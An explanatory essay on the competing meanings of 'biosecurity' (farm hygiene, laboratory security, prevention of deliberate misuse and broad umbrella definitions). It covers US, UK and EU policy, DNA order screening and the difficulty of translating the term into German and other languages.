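A laboratory guard has to ask who visitors are and what they want, because the worry is that someone might carry a dangerous microbe out. Farmers worry instead about what visitors might carry in on their boots. Even a farmer's oldest friend has to use the footbath, since anyone can carry a virus.

Officials who assess the risk from imported hatching eggs estimate how likely a virus is to arrive. But for laboratory biosecurity, WHO allows assessors to set likelihood aside and concentrate on the consequences, partly because a person's intentions are hard to judge.

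Suppose a ministry tells a veterinary research station to "strengthen biosecurity". The station keeps cattle and, in another building, a freezer containing foot-and-mouth virus. The herd manager would order fencing, disinfectant and a longer quarantine for new animals. The head of the laboratory would turn to WHO's guidance, which explicitly covers veterinary laboratories, and ask for better locks and background checks. An engineer who had read Article 16 of the Animal Health Law might improve the air filters to stop the virus from escaping and infecting the herd.

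All three would be following a recognised use of the word, but the budget might cover only one of them. Even if they used the same measure, such as a visitors' book, the herd manager would need to know which farms a visitor had been to that week, while laboratory staff would need to know who authorised the visit. Neither check can replace the other, because an authorised vet might have come straight from an infected farm and a thief might carry no infection.

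WHO's 2024 guidance warns readers not to confuse its sense of "biosecurity" with the agricultural and environmental one. The warning is little help at the station, where both senses apply. The ministry would do better to say whether it wants to keep infection out of the herd, contain the virus in the laboratory or prevent theft from the freezer.

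## National security biosecurity: defence against weapons and deliberate misuse

Misuse biosecurity covers anyone who wants to cause harm with biology, including thieves who target laboratories and people who may never need to enter one. Its measures are not tied to a particular building and range from rules on which experiments a government will fund to checks on who may buy DNA.

NTI's definition, the clearest statement of this sense, assigns what it calls "accidental misuse" to biosafety instead. NTI accepts that the agricultural and laboratory definitions still suit the people who use them, but thinks they don't deal with new ways of engineering organisms. For example, after the anthrax letters of 2001, the American government expanded its Select Agent Program to regulate the possession, use and transfer of a list of agents it considered especially risky, but such a list cannot include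 organisms that nobody has made yet. CRISPR, a gene-editing technique published in 2012, made it much easier to cut, add and delete stretches of DNA. NTI counts it among the developments that led the field to look beyond lists.

Accidents can be hard to separate from misuse, because a single project can involve carelessness by one person and malice by another. For example, scientists might publish a way to make a virus resist vaccines without considering who might read it. They would be careless at worst, but a reader who used the method to make a weapon would be acting deliberately. A rule requiring the scientists to go to a review board before publishing would count as misuse biosecurity, because it guards against deliberate misuse by such a reader.

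### From microbes to knowledge

The US government made this extension official through the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert committee it created in 2004. An early version of the US health department's *NSABB Charter* describes the board's task as "biosecurity oversight of dual use research". In the charter, dual-use research is biological research that has a legitimate scientific purpose but that somebody could misuse to threaten public health or national security.

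A 2001 experiment on mousepox, a disease of mice, shows why the government was worried about research as well as microbes. According to Koblentz, it demonstrated a possible way to engineer a highly virulent, vaccine-resistant form of the smallpox virus. Locking up every vial would not have contained this risk, because the researchers published their work in a journal. Koblentz treats the charter's wording as a separate definition of biosecurity, which covers techniques as well as pathogens and gives scientists some responsibility for how others use their results.

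The board's remit has since grown. Its April 2024 charter, posted on NIH's web page *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, refers to "biosafety and biosecurity oversight of biomedical research". The board's duties include advising on training for people who work in maximum-containment laboratories, so it also deals with biosafety, although its name mentions only "biosecurity". The charter expires after two years unless the government renews it.

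The same page describes a task for the board that involves no microbes. Officials asked the board to study computer models and datasets that could "inadvertently or deliberately" lead to information enabling someone to design a dangerous pathogen. They also asked it to consider options such as testing how well AI models can help with risky biology and checking their users' identities.

### Biodefence, arms control and health security

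Read literally, NTI's definition covers several neighbouring fields, because a treaty against biological weapons and a vaccine stockpile both protect people from deliberate misuse. But these fields have their own names, and largely different people work in them.

| Field | Who acts | Against whom or what | Before or after an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse biosecurity | Research funders, laboratories, DNA suppliers and their regulators | Anyone who might use biology to cause harm | Before |
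| Biodefence | Armed forces, health agencies, vaccine developers | Attackers; in some official usage, any biological incident | They prepare before and respond after |
| Biological arms control | Governments, through treaties and export controls | Mainly other governments' weapons programmes | Mostly before, with investigations after |
| Health security | Health ministries and international bodies | Dangerous disease, whatever its origin | Before and after an outbreak, with or without an attack |

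The division of work makes sense because attackers differ. Koblentz argued in 2010 that states are the most capable of making biological weapons that cause mass casualties, but have the least interest in using them. Governments face strong norms against such weapons, cannot be sure how they would perform and fear retaliation. Some terrorist groups had the interest but had not shown the ability, and criminals had almost no interest or ability. Treaties suit governments, which have reputations and territory to lose, but do little to deter a lone buyer of DNA. A supplier's check might stop that buyer, but would not stop a government that could make the DNA in its own laboratories.

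Arms control can continue after somebody uses a weapon. Britain and four other European countries analysed samples from the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny and concluded that Russia had poisoned him with the toxin epibatidine. The UK government's latest progress report on its biological security strategy, *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), says that Britain presented the findings to the bodies for the chemical and biological weapons treaties. Health security would have contributed little, because a toxin does not start an epidemic.

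Health security includes threats that have no attacker, such as HIV/AIDS, which checks on researchers and DNA buyers would not prevent. In January 2000 the UN Security Council debated HIV/AIDS in Africa, the first time it had treated a health issue as a threat to international security. Koblentz reports that the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, justified the meeting by saying that violent conflict in Africa had killed 200,000 people in the previous year and HIV/AIDS had killed more than 2.2 million.

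Biodefence can even increase the need for misuse biosecurity. Scientists who develop a vaccine against a weapon may have to handle the agent itself, so more defensive research can mean more insiders to watch, as the anthrax case suggests.

### What governments mean now

Recent government texts differ over which threats they cover, and their titles don't reliably indicate their scope. The title of the US National Biodefense Strategy suggests a focus on attacks, but the 2022 version also covers natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents. Mauroni, in *The UK Has a Solid Biological Security Strategy*, argues that American strategies suffer in practice because, unlike the British one, they generally don't set out distinct approaches to specific biological risks. In September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* was still urging the administration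 to update its national strategies.

President Trump's May 2025 order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), is narrower. Most of it concerns "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible and could have serious consequences for society. The definition lists seven outcomes, such as weakening a vaccine or recreating an extinct virus, and applies whether or not the scientist intends harm. The order therefore covers accidents as well as misuse, but not natural outbreaks. The word "biosecurity" appears only once, in a list of fields for the United States to lead globally.

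The order also left American policy unsettled for a time. It gave officials 120 days to revise or replace a 2024 policy on risky research. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, that policy had been due to take effect the day after the order was issued, and institutions had already prepared for it. Officials had 90 days to revise or replace a separate framework for screening DNA orders. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* reports that this deadline passed on 3 August 2025 without new guidance, so it was unclear which standards applied.

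Britain's 2023 strategy covers natural, accidental and deliberate threats, which brings it close to the umbrella definition. Officials seem to treat "biological security" and "biosecurity" as the same thing. The strategy's title uses the first term, while its mission is "a UK-wide approach to biosecurity". The July 2026 progress report records the Navalny findings and the formal eradication of the Colorado beetle, a potato pest. The report uses "biosecurity" for border checks, laboratory procedures and good practice among people who work with plants.

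This breadth affects what a budget figure means. The government has announced more than £1.83 billion for a "Network of National Biosecurity Centres", including £1 billion for Weybridge, the home of the government's main animal health laboratory, and £580 million for the defence laboratory at Porton Down. More than half of the money is therefore for a site best known for its work on diseases such as bird flu, but a reader who knew only NTI's definition might think that all of it was for stopping attackers.

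The European Union's proposed Biotech Act comes closest to NTI's sense. The European Commission summarises the relevant aim as "introducing biosecurity safeguards to prevent misuse of biotechnology". Its proposal, the *European Biotech Act* (2025), puts these safeguards in a chapter on biodefence and misuse, which is not about natural outbreaks. The safeguards apply to a short list of "biotechnology products of concern", such as certain DNA sequences and the machines that can make them. The Commission published the proposal in December 2025, and it becomes law only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it.

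If they do, "biosecurity" will have two meanings in EU legislation, because the Animal Health Law already uses the word for measures such as fences and disinfectant. The proposal also broadens "biodefence" by letting projects that prevent misuse qualify as "biodefence capability projects". Officials could give projects with that label special consideration for funding, including from defence budgets, and national authorities could choose to count related spending towards their defence targets.

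### A harmful DNA sequence bought from a supplier

Many biologists no longer need to extract a gene from an organism. They send a sequence, the order of the chemical letters in a piece of DNA, to a company that makes the molecule and posts it to them. Researchers use such DNA to develop vaccines and tests, among much else. The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* warns that the same service could help hostile actors to obtain components of dangerous biological systems, including pathogens. (Nucleic acids are DNA and its chemical relative RNA.)

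Suppose a customer who intends to cause harm orders a sequence from a dangerous virus, and a supplier makes the DNA and ships it. Nobody has broken into a laboratory or stolen a sample, and if the sequence is public, the customer has not stolen any information either. WHO's definition of laboratory biosecurity does include misuse, but a laboratory's locks, staff checks and audits would not have stopped this sale, because they protect what the laboratory already holds.

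Of the senses in use, only misuse biosecurity gives somebody the job of questioning the order before the company fills it. A biosafety officer could make sure that the supplier's staff handled the material safely, but the company would still ship the harmful order. A border inspector looking for pests would find only a small tube of DNA, and the parcel might not cross a border. Biodefence and health security might limit the damage later.

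Suppliers screen orders, which generally means comparing the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. If either check raises a concern, staff can ask for an explanation, refuse the order or alert the authorities. Under the EU proposal, suppliers would have to verify that a customer has a "legitimate need and peaceful purposes" before selling a listed product, and could not sell one to the general public. They would have to report suspicious transactions and keep records of them for three years. Universities and research institutes would have to make the same checks before passing listed products to anyone outside their organisation.

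Some laboratories can make DNA on a benchtop machine instead of ordering it from a supplier. The Commission wants these machines to screen sequences automatically, because no salesperson sees each request. Approved medicines that contain DNA would be exempt from the check on legitimate need, since regulators have already assessed them.

Screening doesn't separate malice from carelessness as neatly as NTI's definition does. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says British ministers want to stop both terrorists and "careless researchers" from misusing synthetic DNA. Suppliers can rarely tell which kind of customer they have. The European test could catch either, because a careless researcher might have peaceful purposes but no real need for the sequence. NTI's definitions class turning away the terrorist as biosecurity and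 turning away the careless researcher as biosafety, even though the same employee does both using the same form.

Governments also differ over whether screening should be compulsory. Trump's order relies mainly on research funding. It tells agencies that fund life science to make sure researchers buy from suppliers that follow the federal framework. This doesn't cover privately funded buyers, so the order asks for a separate strategy for them. The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes a January 2026 bill that would go further by having the Commerce Department require suppliers to screen orders and customers. Britain has voluntary guidance. In July 2026 the government said it would decide within a year whether to make the guidance legally binding, and The Star reported in August that the next government, under Andy Burnham,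 was considering a law. National rules have limited effect because a customer refused by one country's suppliers may try another's.

### "Biosecurity" in AI policy

Policy documents about AI from 2025 and 2026 mostly use "biosecurity" to mean protection against misuse. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, for example, has a section called "Invest in Biosecurity" about malicious people who might use AI to make harmful pathogens. The section recommends customer checks at DNA suppliers and tests of AI models for biological risks, but does not cover farm hygiene or agricultural pests.

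The EU's proposed Biotech Act makes the same connection. Its preamble warns that advances in biotechnology, coupled with AI, make misuse "faster, cheaper, and more accessible", and it calls for measures against the misuse of AI models in biology. The Act would also set up an Advisory Group on Biosecurity, with experts in biosecurity, biodefence and AI, to alert the Commission to new products of concern. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), includes an appendix of legislative proposals on "Biosecurity and AI". Its chapter on prevention covers general-purpose AI models, biological data, specialised AI tools and the screening of DNA orders.

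Usage varies. The Bloomberg report says AI raises "biosecurity risks due to accidental or deliberate misuse", which includes the accidents that NTI leaves out. Britain's progress report warns that AI could help people make biological weapons, but also describes health officials using AI to predict which strains of bird flu might jump to humans. If a British ministry invited bids for "AI for biosecurity", a company that screens DNA orders and one that monitors poultry sheds could both reasonably apply.

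## Should one word cover every biological threat?

Whether an event counts as a biosecurity matter depends on the definition, as five cases illustrate.

| Case | Agricultural biosecurity | Laboratory biosecurity | Misuse biosecurity | Umbrella definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird flu reaches a farm | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Someone steals an anthrax culture | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A technician catches an infection at work | No | Not under WHO's 2006 definition; unclear under its 2024 one | No | Yes |
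| A natural pandemic | Only in the broadest laws, such as Australia's | No | No | Yes |
| An attack with an engineered virus | Mainly if it threatens crops or livestock | Only if the attacker took material or data from a laboratory | Yes | Yes |

None of the narrower senses clearly covers the technician or the pandemic, but the first case already belongs to biosafety and the second to public health. Supporters of an umbrella definition think this division keeps related problems apart, while opponents think the existing fields work well enough without a new label.

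### Four definitions

In 2010, Koblentz identified four competing definitions of biosecurity. The agricultural definition, which he considers the oldest, first covered pests and diseases of crops and livestock and later expanded to include invasive species. The laboratory definition arose in the late 1990s from fear of bioterrorism. Another concerns the oversight of dual-use research. This is only part of misuse biosecurity, which also covers activities outside research, such as selling DNA to strangers.

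The broadest definition comes from the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. *Globalization, Biosecurity, and the Future of the Life Sciences* (Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, 2006) uses "biosecurity" to mean security against the "inadvertent, inappropriate, or intentional malicious or malevolent use" of dangerous biological agents or biotechnology. It gives biological weapons as an example and also includes "natural outbreaks of newly emergent and epidemic diseases". Koblentz reads this definition as covering threats to plants and animals as well as people.

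The committee that wrote the definition had to look five to ten years ahead for new kinds of biological weapon. It graded "use" by intent. Malevolent use is meant to cause death or serious injury, and malicious use is meant to cause less serious harm. Inappropriate use involves no wish to harm, as when scientists run a risky experiment with too little oversight.

Natural outbreaks fit badly into this scheme. Its wording makes them a kind of "use", although nobody uses anything when a virus passes from a wild animal to a person. The scheme covers the infected technician only if a needle slip counts as "inadvertent use". The committee also mentioned another meaning of biosecurity, a situation in which people have adequate food and basic health.

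### The case for an umbrella

Koblentz supports the Academies' definition because he thinks a common term would help people from different professions, agencies and countries plan together for outbreaks of any origin. His best example is disease surveillance, because early detection limits the damage whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate.

He concedes that people usually overstate such overlaps, and American experience supports this. Collier and Lakoff's *The Problem of Securing Health* describes surveillance systems that local health departments built to catch outbreaks early by tracking signs such as sales of over-the-counter medicines. National security officials hoped to use the same approach to detect a biological attack. But the two groups wanted very different things from the algorithm that flags abnormal rises in symptoms. Health officials, who were used to known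 diseases that recur regularly, wanted good data and alarms that were likely to be right.

A smallpox vaccination programme in 2002 and 2003 fared worse. Health and security officials were working on the same project, but they still had no shared way of deciding what to do. White House security officials feared that Iraq might respond to an invasion by attacking the United States with the virus. Public health experts normally weigh the risk of a disease against the risk of its vaccine, but nobody knew how likely an attack was, and the vaccine's side effects could be fatal. Many hospital staff were unwilling to take that risk. Koblentz gives the target as 500,000 civilians, and Collier and Lakoff as up to ten million emergency and health workers. Fewer than 40,000 people received the vaccine before the government suspended the programme.

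Koblentz also argues that an umbrella term would let governments compare threats they have usually studied separately. These threats differ enormously in scale. The anthrax letters killed five people, while the influenza pandemic of 1918–19 killed around 50 million.

But to make such comparisons, Koblentz has to divide the subject up again. He sorts threats by their source (states, non-state actors or nature) and by whether they endanger states or mainly individuals and communities. He rejects the common view that threats lie on a single spectrum from natural disease through accidents to deliberate attack, because it hides the differences between governments, terrorists and criminals. He also thinks it unhelpful to put all natural diseases in one category. His analysis therefore relies mostly on his categories, which would be just as useful if the subject had another name.

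Koblentz's strongest argument is that a measure against one threat can make another worse, and officials who deal with only one of them may not notice. After 2001 the United States expanded its research on agents that terrorists might use. By 2009 more than 14,000 people worked in over 1,300 American high-containment laboratories. The expansion gave the country more knowledge about possible weapons, but also more people who could steal an agent and more places where an accident could happen. The government introduced new security rules for laboratories in 2002, but Koblentz writes that it did not pay similar attention to biosafety.

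A single accident can also involve more than one profession. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from Pirbright, a high-containment laboratory in England, and caused an outbreak at several nearby farms. That was a biosafety failure for the laboratory and an agricultural biosecurity emergency for the farmers. Someone has to consider both laboratory safety and the risk to farms when a government decides where to put such a laboratory. But a government can give one office that responsibility without calling all the office's work "biosecurity".

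Koblentz admits that the broad definition has serious drawbacks. It is unlikely to displace the narrower definitions, which professions have already adopted. It could attract wide support even though few people can explain it, as critics say of "human security" and "sustainable development". Policymakers might find it harder to set priorities among so many risks, and involving too many interest groups might paralyse policy or limit it to the little they could all accept. He also says that earlier attempts to put it into practice failed.

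Baker (2009), in *The meaning and practice of biosecurity*, looked for some coherence in a journal's special issue on the subject and came to doubt that a unified view was "feasible or useful". Baker points out that some biological threats have little to do with one another. A stolen toxin and an invasive weed, for instance, have different causes and call for different experts.

### The case for a narrow word

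Zmorzynska and Hunger would limit biosecurity to preventing the misuse of science for terrorism, and above all to keeping dangerous agents from people who would misuse them. This mostly means adopting WHO's 2006 definition of laboratory biosecurity. They argue that biosafety rules, public health systems, and animal and plant health services already deal with everything else.

They also argue that if officials label an activity "security", secrecy may make it harder for the public to learn about it and hold anyone to account. Scientists would share less, so colleagues would have less chance to find errors or suggest safer methods. Countries that cannot yet do such research would lose access to its results. Secrecy might also lead other governments to suspect a weapons programme.

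Zmorzynska and Hunger give no example of a health project that became secret because someone called it biosecurity. But a label can evidently arouse suspicion whatever the work involves. Koblentz reports that critics objected to "biosurety", the US military's name for its combined safety and security programme, because the term came from the American nuclear weapons programme and might imply that the United States had biological weapons too.

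A later dispute over bird flu research supports Zmorzynska and Hunger's fear of secrecy, but not their proposal to narrow the meaning of "biosecurity". In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that two journals leave the methods out of papers on making the H5N1 virus spread between mammals. WHO worried that such limits would harm pandemic preparations, and in March 2012 the board supported publishing revised versions in full. The board had wanted to keep the methods from people who might misuse them, which is biosecurity even in the restricted sense. A narrower definition would keep the security label off farm hygiene and vaccination campaigns, but it would not settle the hardest arguments about openness.

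### Did the word move the money?

Zmorzynska and Hunger also argue that a security label diverts funding from everyday diseases. They cite a 2005 study by the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons. The study found that American funding for research on certain bacteria of security concern, including those that cause anthrax and plague, rose about 25-fold between 1999 and 2004. Over the same period, funding for research on HIV and tuberculosis fell by 20 per cent, and funding for research on hepatitis and malaria fell by more.

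More than 750 microbiologists made a similar complaint in an open letter to the journal *Science* in March 2005. NIH (2005), the main American funder of medical research, replied with contrary figures from its infectious disease institute. Between the 2000 and 2004 budget years, the institute's funding for outside research rose by 105 per cent for tuberculosis, 40 per cent for malaria and 88 per cent for hepatitis B and C.

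The tuberculosis figures might be compatible. If the 20 per cent fall covers HIV and tuberculosis combined, a drop in HIV research could outweigh a rise in tuberculosis research, and NIH's reply gives no separate figure for HIV. The claims about malaria and hepatitis are harder to reconcile. The periods start a year apart, which seems too little to explain the difference, so the two sides probably counted different grants. NIH was defending its own budget, but it had direct access to the accounts, so the fall is much less certain than the rise.

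The timing suggests that the attacks of 2001 caused the rise. The institute spent $33 million on biodefence in the 2000 budget year and $42 million in the next, which ended in September 2001. Spending then rose to $187 million in 2002 and $1.6 billion in 2004. NIH attributes the increase to the terrorist attacks of 11 September and the anthrax letters. It also says the government had already decided to spend the new money on biodefence and would have given it to another department if NIH had not received it. If so, most of this money was never available for malaria.

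NIH labeled the budget "biodefense", not "biosecurity", and began using that label only in the 2003 budget year. Limiting "biosecurity" to laboratory theft would not have changed that budget.

The biodefence label did affect how officials allocated the money. General microbiology funds had paid for much of the work on anthrax and plague, and NIH says that moving those projects to the biodefence budget left more for other microbes. Biodefence money also went to drug-resistant tuberculosis and common causes of food poisoning, and research on *Salmonella* grew by 270 per cent in four years. A flexible label can thus help ordinary health research, though it also gives scientists a reason to present their work as defence.

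Security language may even have increased funding to fight a naturally occurring disease. After the UN Security Council debated HIV/AIDS in 2000, international spending on the response in developing countries rose from $1.5 billion that year to $10 billion in 2007. Peter Piot, who led the UN's AIDS programme, said that the council's action had transformed the response. Koblentz largely agrees, although the timing alone is weak evidence that the debate caused the increase.

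He also describes how talk of a threat can attract attackers, a danger that Zmorzynska and Hunger don't mention. American troops in Afghanistan found a memo in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaida's second-in-command, wrote that the group became aware of biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly saying how simple they were to make. Again, the trouble came from what officials said about the weapons, and no definition of biosecurity would have prevented it.

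### Broad definitions that leave out attacks or accidents

Other writers have proposed unifying biosecurity around invasive species. Meyerson and Reaser (2002), in *Biosecurity: Moving toward a Comprehensive Approach*, argued that national biosecurity must include all harmful organisms introduced from elsewhere, "whether or not intent to harm can be established". They wrote soon after the anthrax letters, when bioterrorism had the public's attention. They noted that accidental and other non-terrorist introductions received much less attention, although these cost the United States more than $100 billion a year.

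The best argument for using one word is that investigators may never discover whether someone released an organism on purpose. When West Nile virus appeared in the United States, some people suspected terrorism, but the evidence pointed to an accidental introduction. Officials had to respond to the virus either way. A definition based on intent would have left them unsure whether the outbreak was a biosecurity problem.

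In *Biosecurity from the ecologist's perspective*, Meyerson, Meyerson and Reaser (2009) renewed the call for a broader American definition and pointed out that several other countries already had one. But Meyerson and Reaser's original proposal covers only non-native organisms. It would exclude a technician's infection with a common local bacterium and, read strictly, an attack with a native strain.

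*One Biosecurity* (Hulme, 2020) proposes joining human, animal, plant and environmental health in a single approach to invasive species, because some organisms threaten several of these at once. The giant African snail, for example, eats crops, spreads plant diseases, crowds out native snails and carries a parasite that can cause a form of meningitis in people. A plant health inspector and a doctor might each see only part of the problem. Hulme found that less than 1 per cent of published research on human and animal health dealt with the connections between them.

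Hulme's approach covers the bird flu case and can cover a pandemic, since it treats the spread of a human virus as a biological invasion. It is not designed for the theft of anthrax or an attack with an engineered pathogen. The name "One Biosecurity" is therefore broader than the approach, and a defence official might expect it to include these threats.

Hulme, Dechoum and colleagues (2025), in *One Biosecurity is essential to implement One Health*, report that the intergovernmental science panel on biodiversity has recommended the idea as a framework for controlling invasive species. Researchers still mostly treat biosecurity separately from One Health, a movement to bring human, animal and environmental health together. Hulme and colleagues found 3,169 articles on biosecurity and 3,675 on One Health published since 2000, but only 38 dealt with both. They suggest that the word "biosecurity"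 may be part of the reason, because vets associate it with controlling livestock disease, while people in public health often take it to mean biosafety and the prevention of bioterrorism.

### A loose word can help people cooperate

Perhaps people do not need to agree on a definition. In 1989 the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer described "boundary objects", which different groups can use in their own ways while recognising them as the same thing. For example, loggers, hikers and ecologists might use the same forest map to look for different things. Some social scientists think "biosecurity" works similarly and lets scientists and officials negotiate without first settling what the word means.

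In Israel, for example, a bill introduced in 2004 would have required special permits for some research on dangerous microbes and for publishing the results. Scientists saw this as political interference. The law that parliament passed in 2008 dropped the limits on publication and created a council where researchers sit with police and security officials. The members could begin work while they still disagreed about how far the state should control science. American debates about biosecurity have focused more on what scientists owe to society.

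This is a good defence of the word as the title of a committee or a conference, but it is less convincing when people must design something together. In the American surveillance projects, health and security officials could agree to look for unusual outbreaks, but they disagreed on the threshold their algorithm needed. Laws and budgets also need thresholds. A joint definition may cause further misunderstanding in languages that have one word for both biosafety and biosecurity.

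### Adding an adjective

Koblentz suggests keeping "biosecurity" as the broad term and adding an adjective for the narrower senses, as in "agricultural biosecurity" and "laboratory biosecurity". No profession would have to give up its own usage. WHO already does this to some extent. It shares with FAO a broad definition, quoted by Hulme and colleagues, that covers risks to human, animal and plant life and to the environment. Its guidance for laboratories uses "laboratory biosecurity" for the narrower sense.

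UNEP, the UN's environment programme, lists several definitions of "biosecurity" in its online glossary of environmental law. One begins "In the context of biological terrorism", which narrows the word's meaning as an adjective would. A reader who sees only the word must guess which definition applies.

The adjectives work well for the bird flu outbreak and the stolen culture, but less well for an engineered attack, because no adjective for the misuse sense is in common use. "National biosecurity" covers more than misuse. Meyerson and Reaser use it for a programme that includes weeds and crop pests, and Britain's National Biosecurity Centres include a laboratory for animal disease. For a pandemic, Australian law and Hulme's work use "human biosecurity", though many doctors would say "public health".

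People also tend to drop adjectives when they think the context is clear. This does little harm inside a poultry company, where staff are unlikely to confuse disease control with background checks. But readers in another profession may misunderstand the term, and the author may not be there to explain it.

Another weakness is that "agricultural" and "laboratory" describe a setting, not a threat. If the ministry had told the veterinary research station to strengthen "laboratory biosecurity", the herd manager would have known the order was not about fencing. But the head of the laboratory might still have bought better locks while the engineer improved the air filters. The ministry would have needed a few more words, as in "laboratory biosecurity against theft".

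## Languages that use one word for biosafety and biosecurity

In German, *Sicherheit* means both safety and security, so *Biosicherheit* covers both biosafety and biosecurity. Suppose an inspector writes in English, "The laboratory's biosafety is good, but its biosecurity is poor." A literal German translation is *Die Biosicherheit des Labors ist gut, aber seine Biosicherheit ist schlecht*, which uses the same word for both. Someone translating that back into English without seeing the original couldn't tell which was good and which was poor.

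This translator would at least know that something had gone wrong, but would have no such clue if a sentence contained only one of the two words. "The laboratory must improve its biosecurity" could become "The laboratory must improve its biosafety" after translation into German and back, and the laboratory might then buy air filters instead of locks.

### The German Ethics Council's opinion

The bird flu experiments that troubled the American advisory board in 2011 also worried the German government. In 2012 it asked the national ethics council, the Deutscher Ethikrat, whether Germany's laws and codes of conduct for such research were adequate. The council replied with *Biosicherheit* (2014), an opinion that begins by clarifying what its title means.

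The council defines *Biosicherheit* as the systematic protection of people, animals, plants and the environment from the dangers of handling biological agents. It then explains that the word has two meanings and borrows the English words to separate them, using "Biosafety" for unintended harm and "Biosecurity" for misuse. It keeps *Biosicherheit* as the general term for passages where the difference does not matter.

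The translator of the official English version also needed a general term and chose "biosecurity", so the English word means the whole subject in some sentences and one half of it in others. In its German chapter headings, the council called certain fields *Biosecurity-relevant*, a narrow term, and certain research *biosicherheitsrelevant*, a broad one. Both become "biosecurity-relevant" in English, so readers cannot see the distinction. Elsewhere the translator avoided the problem by translating *biosicherheitsrelevante Forschung* as "dual use research".

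The English definition also leaves out the word "handling" and refers to hazards that may arise "in connection with biological agents". A wild duck that brings bird flu to a farm fits the English definition but not the German one, because nobody was handling the virus.

The English title, *Biosecurity — Freedom and Responsibility of Research*, is easier to defend because it describes the contents more precisely than the German one does. Woopen (2014), the council's chair, told journalists in *Pressekonferenz zur Veröffentlichung der Stellungnahme „Biosicherheit“* that the opinion concentrated on misuse, as the government had asked. For the general term, the translator could have used "biorisk", which a footnote in both versions mentions.

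Silja Vöneky, a lawyer on the council, ran into the same difficulty in a magazine interview. She said in *Ethikrat* that the government had asked whether Germany needed new rules on *Biosicherheit*, "or more precisely, Biosecurity". Germany already had many rules, she explained, but most of them dealt with laboratory accidents and did not add up to a coherent system against misuse. A minister asked whether German law dealt with *Biosicherheit* could therefore truthfully say yes without mentioning that gap.

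### A database of 683 terms

In *Separated by a Common Language*, Andersson, Tomuzia and colleagues (2013) looked at the problem across several languages and professions. They worked at veterinary, food and public health institutes, among others, and did the study for an EU-funded project on bioterrorism.

The researchers began by asking experts in different subjects to propose terms. They gave words that authorities and experts use with people in other fields priority over the names of microbes and techniques that only one discipline uses. Each record contained the term, its definition and source, the field it came from, and any related terms that could cause confusion. The researchers added translations where they had them, nearly all in German or Swedish, and project members often translated the terms themselves.

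By October 2012 the database held 683 records. Of these, 543 had English definitions, which covered 401 distinct terms. ISO's international technical standards supplied 139 definitions and the Codex Alimentarius, the international food code, supplied 110. Only four came from WHO's guidance on laboratory biosecurity.

Specialists from the Swedish Centre for Terminology then helped to analyse the concepts behind the words, and led a workshop where people from different organisations tried to agree on definitions of risk, threat and hazard. "Threat" had at least three meanings: a sign that somebody may do harm, an intention to do it, and a natural danger. "Risk assessment" was also difficult, because the food code includes hazard identification in it, while the animal health guidelines treat that as a separate step. The specialists doubted that every entry in the database was a proper term,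 because a term needs a clearly delimited concept. Entries for organisms and measurements usually had one, but those for activities often did not.

Andersson and colleagues also compared English, Italian, German, Swedish, Dutch, French and Danish. They started from concepts, such as preventing unintentional release and preventing intentional acts, and listed each language's word for them. German had *Biosicherheit* for both, while Dutch borrowed both English words. German was more exact than English about threats, with *Drohung* for a spoken threat, *Bedrohung* for an intentional one and *Gefahr* for a natural one. English calls all three "threat". In a note to the comparison, they also warn that "biosecurity" has several senses in English.

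Andersson and colleagues did not propose a standard vocabulary. They concluded that a joint definition of a word like "biosecurity" would be broad and would probably not match how anyone used it in practice. Without a reference to each field's own definition, they wrote, a joint definition "might be useless or even misleading".

Andersson and colleagues reason that people rely on more than definitions. If an epidemiologist and a police officer are both asked for a risk assessment, each will follow the procedure they know. They could share a definition and still not know which procedure to use, and sharing it could make them more confident that they had understood each other. Andersson and colleagues therefore recommend teaching specialists to explain themselves without jargon and compiling existing glossaries into a searchable collection. Their reasoning counts against umbrella definitions,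 at least when somebody has to act on the word.

The study is good evidence that the words differ, but the researchers did not measure any resulting harm. They did not test whether readers misunderstood particular sentences, count mistranslations or trace any injury or delay to a mistranslation. They also looked for terms that mattered between professions, so the database cannot show how common such problems are in ordinary documents. They cite a European report on security research for the claim that misunderstandings can be fatal, and an evaluation of an emergency exercise for the claim that doubts about words such as "bioterrorism" and "biocrime" can slow a response.

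### Coined words and conflicting lists

Several languages have coined a separate word for biosecurity. The German, Swedish, Danish and Italian words below come from Andersson and colleagues, and the Spanish, Russian and Chinese words come from several sources. Rivas (2009) compares different organisations' usage in *Biosafety y biosecurity*, an article in a bulletin for the EU's Spanish translators. The other sources are FAO's online thesaurus; the glossary on InforMEA, a UN website on environmental treaties; and DeCS, a thesaurus for health libraries with terms in Spanish, Portuguese, English and French.

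| Language | Biosafety | Biosecurity | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | *Biosicherheit* | *Biosicherheit*, or the English word | Vets use *Biosicherheit* for farm measures too |
| Swedish | *biosäkerhet* | *biosäkerhet*, or *bioskydd* ("bioprotection") | The separate word is only an alternative |
| Danish | *biosikkerhed* | *biosikring* | The two words look alike |
| Italian | *biosicurezza* | *bioprotezione*, or *biosicurezza* | The older word can still mean either |
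| Spanish | *bioseguridad* | *bioprotección*, *biocustodia*, *bioaseguramiento* or *bioseguridad* | The choice depends on the organisation |
| Russian | биобезопасность (*biobezopasnost*) | биологическая безопасность (*biologicheskaya bezopasnost*) or биозащита (*biozashchita*) | The first two differ only in that one shortens "biological" |
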